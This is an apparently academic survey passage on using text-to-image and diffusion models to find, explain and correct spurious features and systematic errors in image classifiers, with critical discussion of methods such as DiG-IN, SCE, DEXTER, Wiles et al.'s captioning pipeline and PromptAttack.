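Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes a prompt as 77 × 768 numbers. The program can adjust a separate copy of these for each of the 25 steps, and as many again for the empty prompt. That makes nearly 3 million adjustable numbers, almost four times the 786,432 pixel values in the picture, so the generator doesn't keep the images natural by limiting the program's choices. In principle, the program could still find an invisible pattern that fools the classifier. Denoising tends to remove such patterns, and averaging over noisy crops makes them less effective, but neither is certain to prevent this.

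### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Good classifiers agree on most test images, so a test set reveals little about how they differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, generated images that one classifier confidently assigned to one class and a second classifier to another. They did this for classifiers trained on MNIST and for others trained on CIFAR-10. They also asked people to judge how likely each class was to be present, which helps identify which classifier is wrong, since disagreement alone shows only that at least one is. The classifiers that best predicted these judgements modelled how images are distributed as well as how to label them. The best on MNIST was built from variational autoencoders, and the best on CIFAR-10 was a hybrid called a joint energy model, but no classifier fully matched the human judgements.

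Augustin and colleagues maximise the difference between two classifiers' confidence in the same class y:

S = confidence of f in y − confidence of g in y

In one comparison, f was an adversarially robust transformer and g was the same kind of network with ordinary training. Both usually recognised the initial pictures. The search turned these into smooth, cartoon-like versions with the same shapes, and the ordinary network's confidence fell to zero. When f and g were swapped, the images gained texture and lost their original shapes. This agrees with the shape bias that robust models show on cue-conflict images. The swap is a good control because the generator and starting pictures were the same both times.

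Augustin and colleagues then looked for images that zero-shot CLIP assigned to a class but ConvNeXt-B, a CNN trained on ImageNet, did not. A zero-shot classifier is not trained on ImageNet's labels and matches each picture to the written class names. To check the errors, they searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web pictures, for similar real images.

| Class chosen by CLIP | What the generated image shows | Real pictures |
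|---|---|---|
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge | Many with the same error |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | Many with the same error |
| Waffle iron | Waffles | Same error, but ConvNeXt-B is also confident on some waffles |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space | Few that fit |

CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name but miss how they combine. Replacing ConvNeXt-B with a transformer changed the errors very little, so they probably come from CLIP rather than from the choice of comparison model.

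Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so it may conflate waffle irons with waffles as the classifier does and generate waffles from the start. That would make the error easier to find, but "waffle iron" is still the wrong label for a picture that people agree shows only waffles, whatever produced it. The generator's tendencies are a much bigger problem for claims about why a prediction changed.

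Augustin and colleagues found the real pictures with a retrieval tool that itself uses CLIP, so these pictures don't give an error rate. An error rate is available for the bridges because ImageNet has a class for stone arch bridges, "viaduct". Zero-shot CLIP labelled 14 per cent of that class's validation images "steel arch bridge". That is seven of 50 photographs, which a developer could have found in a table of the test errors. No test set would have revealed the spoon errors, because ImageNet has no class for a metal spoon on a table.

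### What a neuron responds to

A photograph that strongly activates a neuron usually contains several objects, and any of them may be responsible. Augustin and colleagues therefore steer the image generator to maximise the neuron's activity directly. For four neurons that all seemed to respond to "water", the generated images showed four different kinds of water, and each neuron responded strongly only to its own kind.

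They also start from real photographs. The program finds the noise and encoded prompts that reproduce a photograph, then raises or lowers the neuron's activity while penalising changes to the class object. Singla and Feizi had marked one neuron for "fiddler crab" as spurious. Raising its activity added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. The same happened with dry grass for "prairie chicken".

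Augustin and colleagues take this as a strong sign that sand and grass are harmful spurious features. But the crab is still in every picture, so the edits don't test the effect of sand alone. The researchers ran the stricter test on two of the logit components that Neuhaus and colleagues labelled. Starting from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, they maximised the "great white shark" component. The surface of the water changed, and the classifier predicted "great white shark" even though the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark appeared.

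The penalty partly determines where the changes appear. Because it discourages changes to the crab, the program has to add sand, or anything else that works, to the background. Augustin and colleagues measured what share of a neuron's heat map lay outside the object in the edited pictures. The share was 0.77 to 0.86 for four spurious neurons and 0.31 to 0.50 for four neurons that respond to the object itself. The difference between the groups is informative, but as the researchers acknowledge, the penalty raises the share for both.

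### Counterfactual images, from adversarial networks to diffusion

A counterfactual image is a minimally changed version of a picture that the classifier assigns to another class. The search for one usually maximises

log(confidence in the new class) − penalty for differences from the original

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2019) uses a generative adversarial network that takes a picture and a desired confidence and produces a series of versions running from one class to the other. In one test, a CelebA "smiling" classifier had been trained on data that linked smiling with gender. The series changed the person's apparent gender along with the smile.

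*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which includes the classifier in the generator's training because an ordinary generator may have no separate control for a cue that the classifier uses. StylEx then adjusts the generator's controls one at a time and keeps those that change the prediction most. For a classifier of perceived age, one control adds or removes glasses.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), or DVCE, brought the approach to ImageNet. It guides a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient, but the gradient of an ordinary classifier mostly produces invisible changes. DVCE therefore keeps the gradient close to that of a second, adversarially robust classifier. The edits look better, but some of what they show may come from the robust classifier rather than the one being studied.

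Augustin and colleagues' own method for making counterfactuals doesn't need a robust classifier. Their program captions the photograph, replaces the class name in the caption, generates a new picture with the original layout, and optimises it for 20 steps. They asked 30 people to compare these images with those from DVCE on 30 pairs of similar classes.

| Judgement | DVCE | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
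| Looks realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Shows meaningful features of the new class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Changes mainly the class object | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Better of the two | 18.1% | 59.5% |

None of these four questions tests whether the picture explains the classifier. A generator that made a good example of the new class without using the classifier would do well on all of them.

For counterfactuals, the penalty applies only to the background, so the object can change freely while its surroundings stay fixed. This is the reverse of the neuron experiments. If a classifier recognised fireboats mainly by their water jets, the program would still have to alter the boat. These counterfactuals are therefore poorly suited to finding spurious features in the background.

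Counterfactuals work better when the suspected fault is in the object. Augustin and colleagues took images of stone bridges that CLIP had labelled "steel arch bridge" and generated versions that it labelled "viaduct". The arches changed shape, so the researchers concluded that CLIP separates the classes by the arch rather than the material. Counterfactuals also helped to show that most of the apparent errors of EVA02, a network with 90.05 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, came from ambiguous or wrong labels.

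### Telling the classifier's cues from the generator's habits

Suppose that a counterfactual for "not blond" darkens a woman's hair and also gives her a beard. The classifier may have learned that men are rarely blond, which is true of the faces in CelebA. But the classifier might depend only on the hair, while a generator trained on the same faces may have learned the same correlation and may add the beard whenever it darkens hair. Training both networks on the same pictures makes this confusion likely.

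Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, make the general objection that images from a separately trained generator need not reflect the classifier's decision boundary. Several controls can help:

| Control | What stays the same | Result that points to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt without using the classifier | Generator and photograph | The change appears only with the classifier's guidance |
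| Use a classifier known not to rely on the cue | Generator and photograph | The change disappears |
| Undo one visible change at a time | Classifier and the rest of the picture | The old prediction returns when one particular change is undone |
| Collect photographs with and without the cue | Classifier | The prediction follows the cue |

Augustin and colleagues show the first control for a few pictures. When they replaced "Walker hound" with "redbone", another breed, in the caption, the classifier's confidence in "redbone" was 0.00 before optimisation and 0.99 after it. For a cabbage turned into a cauliflower, the confidence rose from 0.02 to 0.99. The classifier's contribution must be in the difference between the edited pictures before and after optimisation. A viewer who compares the final picture only with the original photograph will also attribute the generator's changes to the classifier.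 Augustin and colleagues also ran the same edits with four different classifiers and got visibly different pictures, so the classifier does affect the result. However, none of the four was known to lack a particular cue.

Undoing changes one at a time is the most direct test of a cause. In the example, the experimenter would paste the original chin back into the edited picture and, in a separate test, the original hair. This is a variant of the removal test from CLEVR, and it needs no new generator.

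Chowdhury and colleagues propose a different remedy, called Mirror-CFE. It takes the photograph's features from the classifier's last layers and reflects them across the boundary between the two classes. A decoder then turns points along the path between the original and reflected features into pictures. The classifier's boundary therefore determines exactly how the features change. But the decoder is itself trained to make realistic pictures, so it can introduce its own biases. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that a simple penalty for differing from the original caused the decoder to add invisible noise to the picture.

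Invisible noise is a separate problem from the generator's tendencies. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that even a realistic edit can flip a prediction through a local quirk of the network. To test for this, they train a second network, starting from different random weights, to reproduce the first one's outputs. They count a flip as adversarial if the edited picture changes the first network's prediction but not the second's.

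The paper compares its own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), with three earlier diffusion methods (ACE, DiME and FastDiME). One classifier recognised blond hair in CelebA. Another recognised smiles, but its training pictures had a copyright tag that was correlated with smiling. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the share of all attempts that flipped both networks.

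| Classifier | Method | Flipped the classifier | Of these, also flipped the copy | Flipped both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | ACE | 51.0% | 80.4% | 41% |
| Blond | DiME | 92.0% | 64.1% | 59% |
| Blond | FastDiME | 75.0% | 52.3% | 39% |
| Blond | SCE | 91.0% | 97.8% | 89% |
| Smiling, with tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| Smiling, with tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| Smiling, with tag | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
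| Smiling, with tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% |

DiME's 88.5 per cent rate of flipped labels is not enough to show that it succeeded. SCE's advantage is real but probably smaller than it appears in the table, because SCE takes its gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier, so it searches on one copy and passes a test on another. The test may also reject a genuine fault of the original network that the copy didn't pick up.

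A picture that flips the copy's prediction can still contain unrelated changes introduced by the generator. If the generator adds a beard whenever it darkens hair, both networks' predictions will flip and the beard will still be in the picture. SCE helps by blocking the change it used in one counterfactual and searching for another. For the blond classifier, one picture darkened the hair and another changed the face towards the other gender. The second is better evidence that the classifier uses gender, because it flips the prediction without relying on the hair change.

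### Measuring which other attributes an edit changes

Looking through thousands of edited faces for unexpected changes is slow, so Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, let other classifiers do it. They encode a face with an autoencoder, move its latent vector against the gradient of one classifier, say "smiling", and decode the result. They stop when the prediction has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. Then they run other attribute classifiers on the faces before and after the edit:

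relative change = change in the other classifier's output / change in the first classifier's output

A value of 1 means both outputs fall equally, 0 means the other output doesn't change, and −1 means the other output rises by as much as the first falls.

To validate the measure, they built a biased classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to that of the "smiling" classifier. On an example face, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed.

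The test shows that the calculation works, but it was an easy one. The biased classifier contained the same eyebrow classifier that measured the bias, so any edit that exploited the added term was certain to show up in the measurement. The figure of 0.97 also overstates how much the prediction depended on the eyebrows, because relative change measures only how much the eyebrow output changed for each point of change in the combined output. The eyebrow output fell by 0.97 points for each point by which the combined output fell, but with a weight of 0.3 it accounted for only 0.29 of that point. The smile accounted for the other 0.71.

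Cohen and colleagues then compared averages over 400 faces per class with the correlations in the training labels. "Male" and "big nose" often occur together in the labels, but the edits for one hardly affected the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are almost unrelated in the labels, yet their relative change was high. They conclude that the classifier introduced this link.

There are two other possible explanations. The autoencoder may be unable to sharpen or flatten a nose without also moving the mouth, which could be tested by making the same edits with a different autoencoder. The 40 classifiers also share every layer except the last, so an odd pattern that affects one output could easily affect others. Measuring the edits with a separately trained network would test this.

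The Waterbirds dataset is a better test. Its images show land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match their habitats, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. Cohen and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods meant to prevent this. The AUC here measures how well a classifier tells the two kinds of bird apart.

| Training | Relative change, water background | Relative change, land background | AUC |
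|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

Of the three classifiers, the more accurate ones have smaller relative changes. Three classifiers provide only modest evidence, but their accuracy doesn't depend on any generated image. The sizes of the changes are less trustworthy than their order, because GroupDRO's AUC is far better while its relative changes are only about a third smaller.

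### Turning generated images into a written report

Edited pictures still need someone to describe them, a task that *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) gives to language models. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, chooses words for a prompt, and Stable Diffusion generates a picture from it. The method then uses the classifier's gradient to change which words BERT chooses. The resulting prompt consists of readable words, unlike DiG-IN's adjusted prompts. A second language model captions 50 of the pictures and writes a report from the captions. Finding the prompt takes about ten minutes per class, and no training images are needed.

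Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes. Salient ImageNet lists mainly spurious features for half of these classes and features of the object for the other half. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that a robust ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with object features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
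| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

Nearly all of DEXTER's gain is in the spurious group. This suggests that it finds context the classifier relies on, although object classes had less room to improve. ChatGPT's descriptions didn't help, so longer prompts alone don't explain the gain.

A language model may also invent a cue that sounds plausible. To check for this, Carnemolla and colleagues extracted visual cues from each report and added them to the prompt "a picture of [class]". The average success rate rose from 64.73 to 81.06 per cent, a gain of 16.33 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.43 to 25.24). The rate rose for twenty classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three.

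They call the explanations strongly grounded, but this test doesn't show whether a gain comes from the classifier or the generator. "Miniskirt" gained the most, 81 points, from the cue "women wearing miniskirts", which only repeats the class and probably helped Stable Diffusion draw it. "Puck" rose from 0 to 79 when the prompt included ice-hockey play. This may mean that the classifier relies on players, or that "a picture of a puck" alone doesn't produce a hockey puck. "Snorkel" rose from 41 to 94 with young people and sharks, a more suspicious cue. Prompts with the cue but without the class name would show whether sharks alone trigger "snorkel", and photographs of sharks would show whether the effect extends beyond generated images.

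Another test started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for "tiger". The final success rate was 76.8 per cent, against 75.4 without the misleading word. The search therefore recovers from a bad start, but Stable Diffusion generated the pictures in both cases, so the test did not remove the effect of that model's tendencies.

The best evidence for DEXTER comes from real photographs. Carnemolla and colleagues used its words to find subgroups in CelebA and Waterbirds, then retrained the classifier to do well on all of them. Accuracy on the worst subgroup was 91.3 per cent for CelebA and 90.5 for Waterbirds. Ordinary training gave 47.7 and 62.6 per cent, and retraining with the true subgroup labels gave 90.0 and 89.9. The words are evidently accurate enough to replace those labels, at least for these two well-known biases, which a few words can describe.

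To evaluate the reports, the researchers trained classifiers to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, with and without a gender imbalance in the training data. A hundred crowd workers, who knew which classifier had the imbalance, rated how well each report identified the imbalance or its absence, giving an average score of 4.0 out of 5.

### Using counterfactuals to correct the classifier

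A counterfactual that changes the classifier's prediction without changing the feature the label describes can become a training image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses such images to retrain a classifier in a loop. SCE generates a counterfactual for each training image, and a teacher decides whether the relevant feature really changed. If a smiling face lost only its copyright tag, the teacher labels it "smiling" and the picture joins the training set. The classifier then trains again.

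The table gives accuracy averaged over four equally weighted groups (each class with and without the misleading cue). For the third column, the same diffusion model varied the training images at random, without guidance from the classifier.

| Task | Original classifier | Random variations | Best other method | Counterfactual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | 51.1 | 54.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
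| Smiling, with copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue images | 55.3 | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Type of ovarian follicle | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The follicle task comes from industry, and its misleading cue, size, arises naturally. Before the correction, counterfactuals changed the follicle's size, and afterwards they changed the inner cells that define its type.

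The generator's tendencies alone can't explain these gains, because the random variations come from the same generator. But the random variations also lack the teacher's labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier's guidance. On the task with the squares, the classifier did no better than chance when the teacher answered at random, so the labels clearly matter. The method of generating the counterfactuals also matters. Accuracy on the tissue images fell from 55.3 to 48.4 per cent when DiME replaced SCE.

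The correction loop doesn't need the perfect labels for the misleading cue that the other methods received. But the teacher in the main experiments was a network trained on data without the misleading correlation, and a developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. A human teacher also improved the classifier, though only on the squares, where the right answer is obvious.

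SCE needs about 50 seconds per counterfactual, which limits how many pictures the loop can use. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, avoid the search altogether. A frozen model such as CLIP turns the photograph into a vector z, and a diffusion decoder can turn such vectors back into pictures. They approximate the classifier by a weighted sum w·z, then move z along one chosen direction v, for instance one related to hair colour:

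z′ = z − 2 (w·z / w·v) v

This reverses the sign of the weighted sum, because w·z′ = w·z − 2 w·z = −w·z. Each direction gives its own counterfactual, so one photograph yields several edits, each changing something different.

The method makes about 64 pictures per second for the squares and 12 for CelebA faces. On the blond-hair classifier, 42 per cent of the method's pictures changed the predictions of both the classifier and a retrained copy, compared with 92 per cent for SCE, but the method still produces over 250 times as many successful pictures per second as SCE. Correcting classifiers with these pictures raised average group accuracy from 74.3 to 78.3 per cent for a ResNet-18 trained on blond hair, and from 55.0 to 72.3 per cent for a simple classifier built directly on CLIP's vectors.

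The method can go wrong when the classifier barely uses a direction v, because the formula then divides by a w·v close to zero and the step becomes very large. With w·z = 2 and w·v = 0.1, the vector moves by 40 units along v. The decoder was not trained on such vectors, and it may draw a dramatic change for a cue that has almost no effect on the classifier's output. Every picture should therefore be shown with its step length, since a short step indicates that the classifier depends on that direction.

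## Searching over text descriptions for conditions that cause errors

An edited picture shows one case in which a prediction changed. To fix a classifier, a developer needs to know the conditions under which it fails, and a short description such as "a fly on a flower" is easier to act on than a picture. Several methods therefore search over descriptions, using a text-to-image model to generate many pictures for each description and comparing the error rates. These methods need only the classifier's predictions, whereas classifier-guided diffusion also needs its gradients.

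### Captioning the mistakes and generating again

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, combined two existing models. Imagen turns a prompt into pictures, and Flamingo writes captions for pictures. For each class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and record how often the classifier gets them wrong.
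2. Group the misclassified pictures by the wrong label and by visual similarity.
3. Caption each group in a few short sentences, such as "the background is blurred" and "it is on a yellow flower". The caption must begin with the plain prompt, so it always names the true class.
4. Generate new pictures from the caption and measure the error rate again.
5. Try each sentence of the caption on its own, then drop adjectives from the best one.

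A description z is a failure description for class y if

P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y)

Here f(x) is the classifier's prediction for picture x. The pictures on the left side come from a prompt with the class and the description, and those on the right come from a prompt with the class alone. Replacing "f(x) ≠ y" with "f(x) = that label" on both sides lets us study a single wrong label.

Step 4 matters most because a caption describes whatever is in the misclassified pictures, including things that don't affect the classifier. Testing new pictures made from the caption shows whether the classifier makes more errors on pictures that fit the description.

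Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They counted only serious errors, where none of the classifier's top three labels was the true class or a close relative of it. They picked three classes at random and chose a wrong label for each by hand.

| Class → wrong label | Description found | All errors: plain prompt | With description | This wrong label: plain prompt | With description | Ratio |
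|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat → snow leopard | The background is green | 0.11% | 0.64% | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 14 |
| Fly → bee | It is on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 497 |
| Crayfish → chain-link fence | It is in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 3,721 |

The flower is probably a spurious feature for "bee", since people often photograph bees on flowers. The net causes a different kind of error. A net looks like a chain-link fence, and the classifier also labelled these pictures "honeycomb", "window screen" and "spider web". It seems to label the net instead of the animal in it, much as the CLEVR classifier mistook a cylinder for a sphere.

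### Why a 3,721-fold increase can still be a rare error

Adding a net to the prompt made the classifier about 3,700 times as likely to label a crayfish picture as a fence. Even then, it made this error on only about one picture in 58. The ratio is so large because the plain prompt produced the error about once in 215,000 pictures.

That baseline depends on the generator as well as the classifier, because the plain prompt sometimes produces a crayfish in a net by chance. If a share s of the plain pictures contain nets, and the classifier treats them like the pictures made with the description, the baseline rate must be at least s × 1.73 per cent, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/s. If Imagen had put nets in a tenth of its plain crayfish pictures, the ratio could have been at most 10 for the same classifier. A ratio of 3,721 implies that Imagen draws a net unprompted in at most about one crayfish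 picture in 3,700.

So the ratio partly measures how unusual the condition is. To estimate how much damage the fault does, a developer needs the error rate under the condition and how often the condition occurs in use. If one crayfish photograph in 1,000 shows a net, then in a million crayfish photographs the classifier would label about 17 netted crayfish as fences, compared with some 9,300 serious errors of all kinds at the baseline rate. For a camera on a fishing boat, where nearly every crayfish is in a net, the relevant rates are 1.73 and 6.31 per cent.

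The ratio is also imprecise. Wiles and colleagues generated pictures until the classifier had given 20 of them the chosen wrong label, so each rate has a standard error of about 22 per cent of its value. The ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2,000 to 7,000. Even the lower end is far above 1, so the direction of the effect is clear. Collecting the 20 baseline errors took 4.3 million plain crayfish pictures, which would take about 50 days to generate at one picture per second.

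### Checks with other generators and real photographs

To check whether the errors came from some peculiarity of Imagen's pictures, Wiles and colleagues generated 30 pictures per prompt with another text-to-image model, DALL·E 2. The ResNet-50 labelled nine of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the plain flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets as fences, but none of the plain crayfish. With Stable Diffusion, adding flowers raised the number of errors of any kind from one to two for flies, and adding nets raised it from four to 16 for crayfish.

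The effect has the same direction for all three generators, although one extra error for flies is weak evidence. Its size differs between generators. Nine errors in 30 bee images is a rate of 30 per cent, whereas the rate for Imagen's pictures was below 1 per cent, so an error rate measured on generated images applies only to the generator that made them.

They then searched Google for 30 real photographs for each of four queries, "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net". Adding "on flower" raised the number of flies misclassified as bees from 0 to 2, and adding "in net" raised the number of crayfish misclassified as fences from 0 to 4. If the added words made no difference, a split as uneven as 0 to 2 would occur about half the time, and one as uneven as 0 to 4 about one time in nine. Neither result is convincing by itself, but all six errors occurred with the longer queries,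 as the descriptions predicted, and the probability that all six would fall on the same side by chance is about 3 per cent. This is modest evidence that the faults extend to real photographs, but the sample is far too small to estimate an error rate.

Even a larger search would leave the cause uncertain. Hoverflies feed at flowers, and many look like bees. Adding "flower" to a query or a prompt may therefore bring up a more bee-like fly as well as a flower. Removing the flower from the misclassified pictures and classifying them again would show whether the flower or the fly's appearance causes the error.

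A broader check covers 36 more pairs of classes, with up to 100 Google photographs per query and five ResNet-50s. Only six pairs produced any of the predicted errors on real photographs. The table shows four of those six, then two that produced none.

| Class → wrong label | Description | Generated images: before → after | Google photographs: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin → hummingbird | It is flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.1% → 10.3% |
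| African chameleon → agama | Orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.7% → 4.4% |
| Lighthouse → submarine | On a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.4% → 2.7% |
| Lighter → candle | It has a flame coming out | 5.4% → 41.7% | 0.7% → 2.6% |
| Envelope → ping-pong ball | White with a red dot | 1.0% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| Feather boa → Maltese dog | White and fluffy | 4.6% → 41.7% | 0% → 0% |

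The robin result is the most persuasive, because the rates after adding the description are similar for generated and real pictures. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the pairs without errors had too few photographs. That explanation is plausible for an error that occurs once in 200 pictures, but not for the envelope or the feather boa. If the classifiers mislabelled white feather boas 40 per cent of the time, 100 photographs would have shown it. Either the search returned few pictures that fitted the description, or the fault is largely confined to Imagen's pictures. Someone would have to look through the photographs to find out which.

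Two vision transformers also have the fault with flies, in a weaker form. The flower raised the rate at which flies were misclassified as bees from 0.0002 to 0.023 per cent for ViT-B/32 and to 0.0027 per cent for the more accurate ViT-B/8.

### Combining attributes systematically

The captioning pipeline can discover only conditions that the generator produces without being asked. For example, it missed the effect of snow on Persian cats, because the generator rarely draws them in snow unless asked, which left too few errors to caption. When Wiles and colleagues thought to ask for Persian cats in snow, the classifier mistook 0.016 per cent of them for snow leopards, five times the rate for the green background that the pipeline had found, and its overall error rate rose to 8.15 per cent.

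PromptAttack removes this dependence by listing the conditions in advance. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues have the user choose attributes, such as colour and background, and list values for each. A template turns every combination of values into a prompt. The method generates several images for each prompt and ranks the combinations by the classifier's typical confidence in the true class.

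The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added, so PromptAttack uses combinatorial testing, an established software-testing technique. With five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car, there are 100 combinations, but 25 well-chosen ones include every pair of values at least once, such as every colour with every background. In their main experiment, Metzen and colleagues used five attributes with 18,720 combinations and tested 1,230, which together covered every combination of values for any three attributes. If a fault occurs only with one particular value of each of the five attributes, there is only about a 7 per cent chance that they tested that combination, although a milder version of the fault may appear with just three of those values.

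Naming the attributes in the prompt widens coverage. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 images with the prompt "An image of a car" and used CLIP to sort them into the 100 attribute combinations. The rarest combination made up less than 0.01 per cent of the images. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 0.5 per cent; a perfectly even split would give each 1 per cent.

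The score for each combination is the median, over 16 pictures, of 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the true class. The median limits the effect of generator mistakes, since three pictures of the wrong object out of 16 will hardly change it. But it will also hardly change if a condition makes the classifier fail on 30 per cent of pictures and leaves its confidence high on the rest.

To test the method on a known fault, the researchers used zero-shot CLIP to distinguish cars from trucks by comparing each picture with the phrases "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck". They then added three phrases describing a chosen colour, background and type of car. If the lowest of the picture's similarities to these three phrases is high enough, the picture fits the whole combination and the classifier outputs "truck".

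Each similarity is multiplied by 100 before the softmax. For example, an image of a car might have a similarity of 0.27 to "car" and 0.22 to "truck". If its lowest similarity to the three added phrases is 0.24, "car" gets 95 per cent of the probability and the classifier answers "car". If the lowest similarity is 0.28, "car" gets only 27 per cent and the classifier answers "truck".

Metzen and colleagues planted 20 such faults, one at a time. With 16 or more pictures per combination, PromptAttack ranked the faulty combination at or near the top of the 100. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better as the generator than two later versions, apparently because it followed the prompts more faithfully.

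This test was easy because the list of combinations included the planted fault in almost the same words, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a CLIP text encoder for its prompts. The researchers also used the test to choose the number of pictures and other settings. The test shows that the ranking works when the user has listed the right attributes, but real faults may depend on something nobody listed.

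### An orange minivan in a snowy forest

Metzen and colleagues applied PromptAttack to five ImageNet classifiers, looking for minivans that the classifiers label as other vehicles. One of the worst prompts was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". For the transformer ViT-B/16, they also changed the attributes one at a time.

| Change to a rear view of a minivan | Labelled "snowplow" |
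|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Small | 0% |
| Orange | 0% |
| Snowy weather | 3% |
| Forest background | 0% |
| All four together | 30% |

A test set that varied one attribute at a time would have missed nearly all of this fault. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and surrounded by snow, and that a rear view hides the plow that would otherwise distinguish the two vehicles.

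On pictures generated from requests for orange minivans in snow, the older network VGG16 answered "snowplow" 25 per cent of the time and ConvNeXt-B only 1 per cent. This suggests that VGG16 made the error, not the generator, because ConvNeXt-B should have recognised the snowplows if a quarter of the pictures had shown them. Any of these methods could use a second, more accurate classifier as a control with little extra effort.

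They also found 16 real photographs in LAION-5B that fitted the prompt. VGG16 labelled eight of them as snowplows and ConvNeXt-B six. The error occurs on real pictures too, but the ranking of the classifiers is much less clear than on generated ones. ConvNeXt-B almost never made the error on generated pictures but made it on more than a third of the photographs, so a developer who chose it for its results on generated pictures would have expected fewer errors on real ones. Photographs of minivans without the snow and orange paint would have been a useful comparison.

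PromptAttack can also search for failures that would insult or harm people. Metzen and colleagues took two networks trained on the full ImageNet collection and tested them on images generated from prompts that varied a person's age, gender, region, hair and background. For pictures of old African men with long hair, one network predicted "ape" 25 per cent of the time, and a larger network of the same design did so 3 per cent of the time. Neither network made this error with the neutral prompt.

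### Faults of the text-to-image model

Every comparison so far depends on the generator drawing what is named in the prompt. Wiles and colleagues checked this by generating ten pictures for each of 200 classes. Of the 2,000 pictures, 3.95 per cent did not show the named class, and 1.45 per cent showed something from the wrong family. The errors were systematic for one class, porcupines. The generator is less reliable when a prompt includes several objects. For example, when asked for a saltshaker with a lemon slice on its side, it drew a lemon but no saltshaker.

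These rates are as large as many of the classifier error rates under study. A generator prompted for a fly on a flower might draw a bee, and the classifier would then be correct to label it a bee. The transformers' results rule out this explanation here. ViT-B/8 labelled only 0.0027 per cent of the flies on flowers as bees. If close to 0.72 per cent of the pictures had shown bees, it would surely have labelled most of them correctly. Where no second classifier is available, a person can check the 20 misclassified pictures per description by eye.

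The generator can also draw the right object but show some varieties too often or too rarely. Perhaps one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues found nine blue ones among 100 generated crayfish they inspected. If the classifier had trouble with blue crayfish, its error rate on the generated images would give them about 900 times too much weight.

Generated pictures also tend to be too easy, so a low error rate on them is not evidence that a classifier is good. The ResNet-50 made serious errors on 0.11, 0.48 and 0.93 per cent of the plain pictures of Persian cats, flies and crayfish, compared with 16, 8 and 18 per cent of ImageNet's own test photographs of them. A web photograph may show a crayfish half hidden on a plate, whereas Imagen usually puts a whole one in the middle of the picture.

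Some failures have no useful text description. The classifier mistook one generated image of a crayfish for a fence. The image's caption mentioned the crayfish's colour, its two antennae and its position facing the camera. A person can see from the image why it might suggest a fence, but new images made from that caption would not reproduce the cause. Metzen and colleagues have the same difficulty with images that share a geometric layout. Classifier-guided diffusion can generate such images, but a person then has to work out what they have in common.

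### The case of the empty plate

A generator's biases can lead a developer to blame the wrong condition for a classifier's errors. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a ResNet-50 recognised only 2 per cent of the resulting plates. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty, on grass or anywhere else, so the missing food may explain errors that a developer would attribute to the grass.

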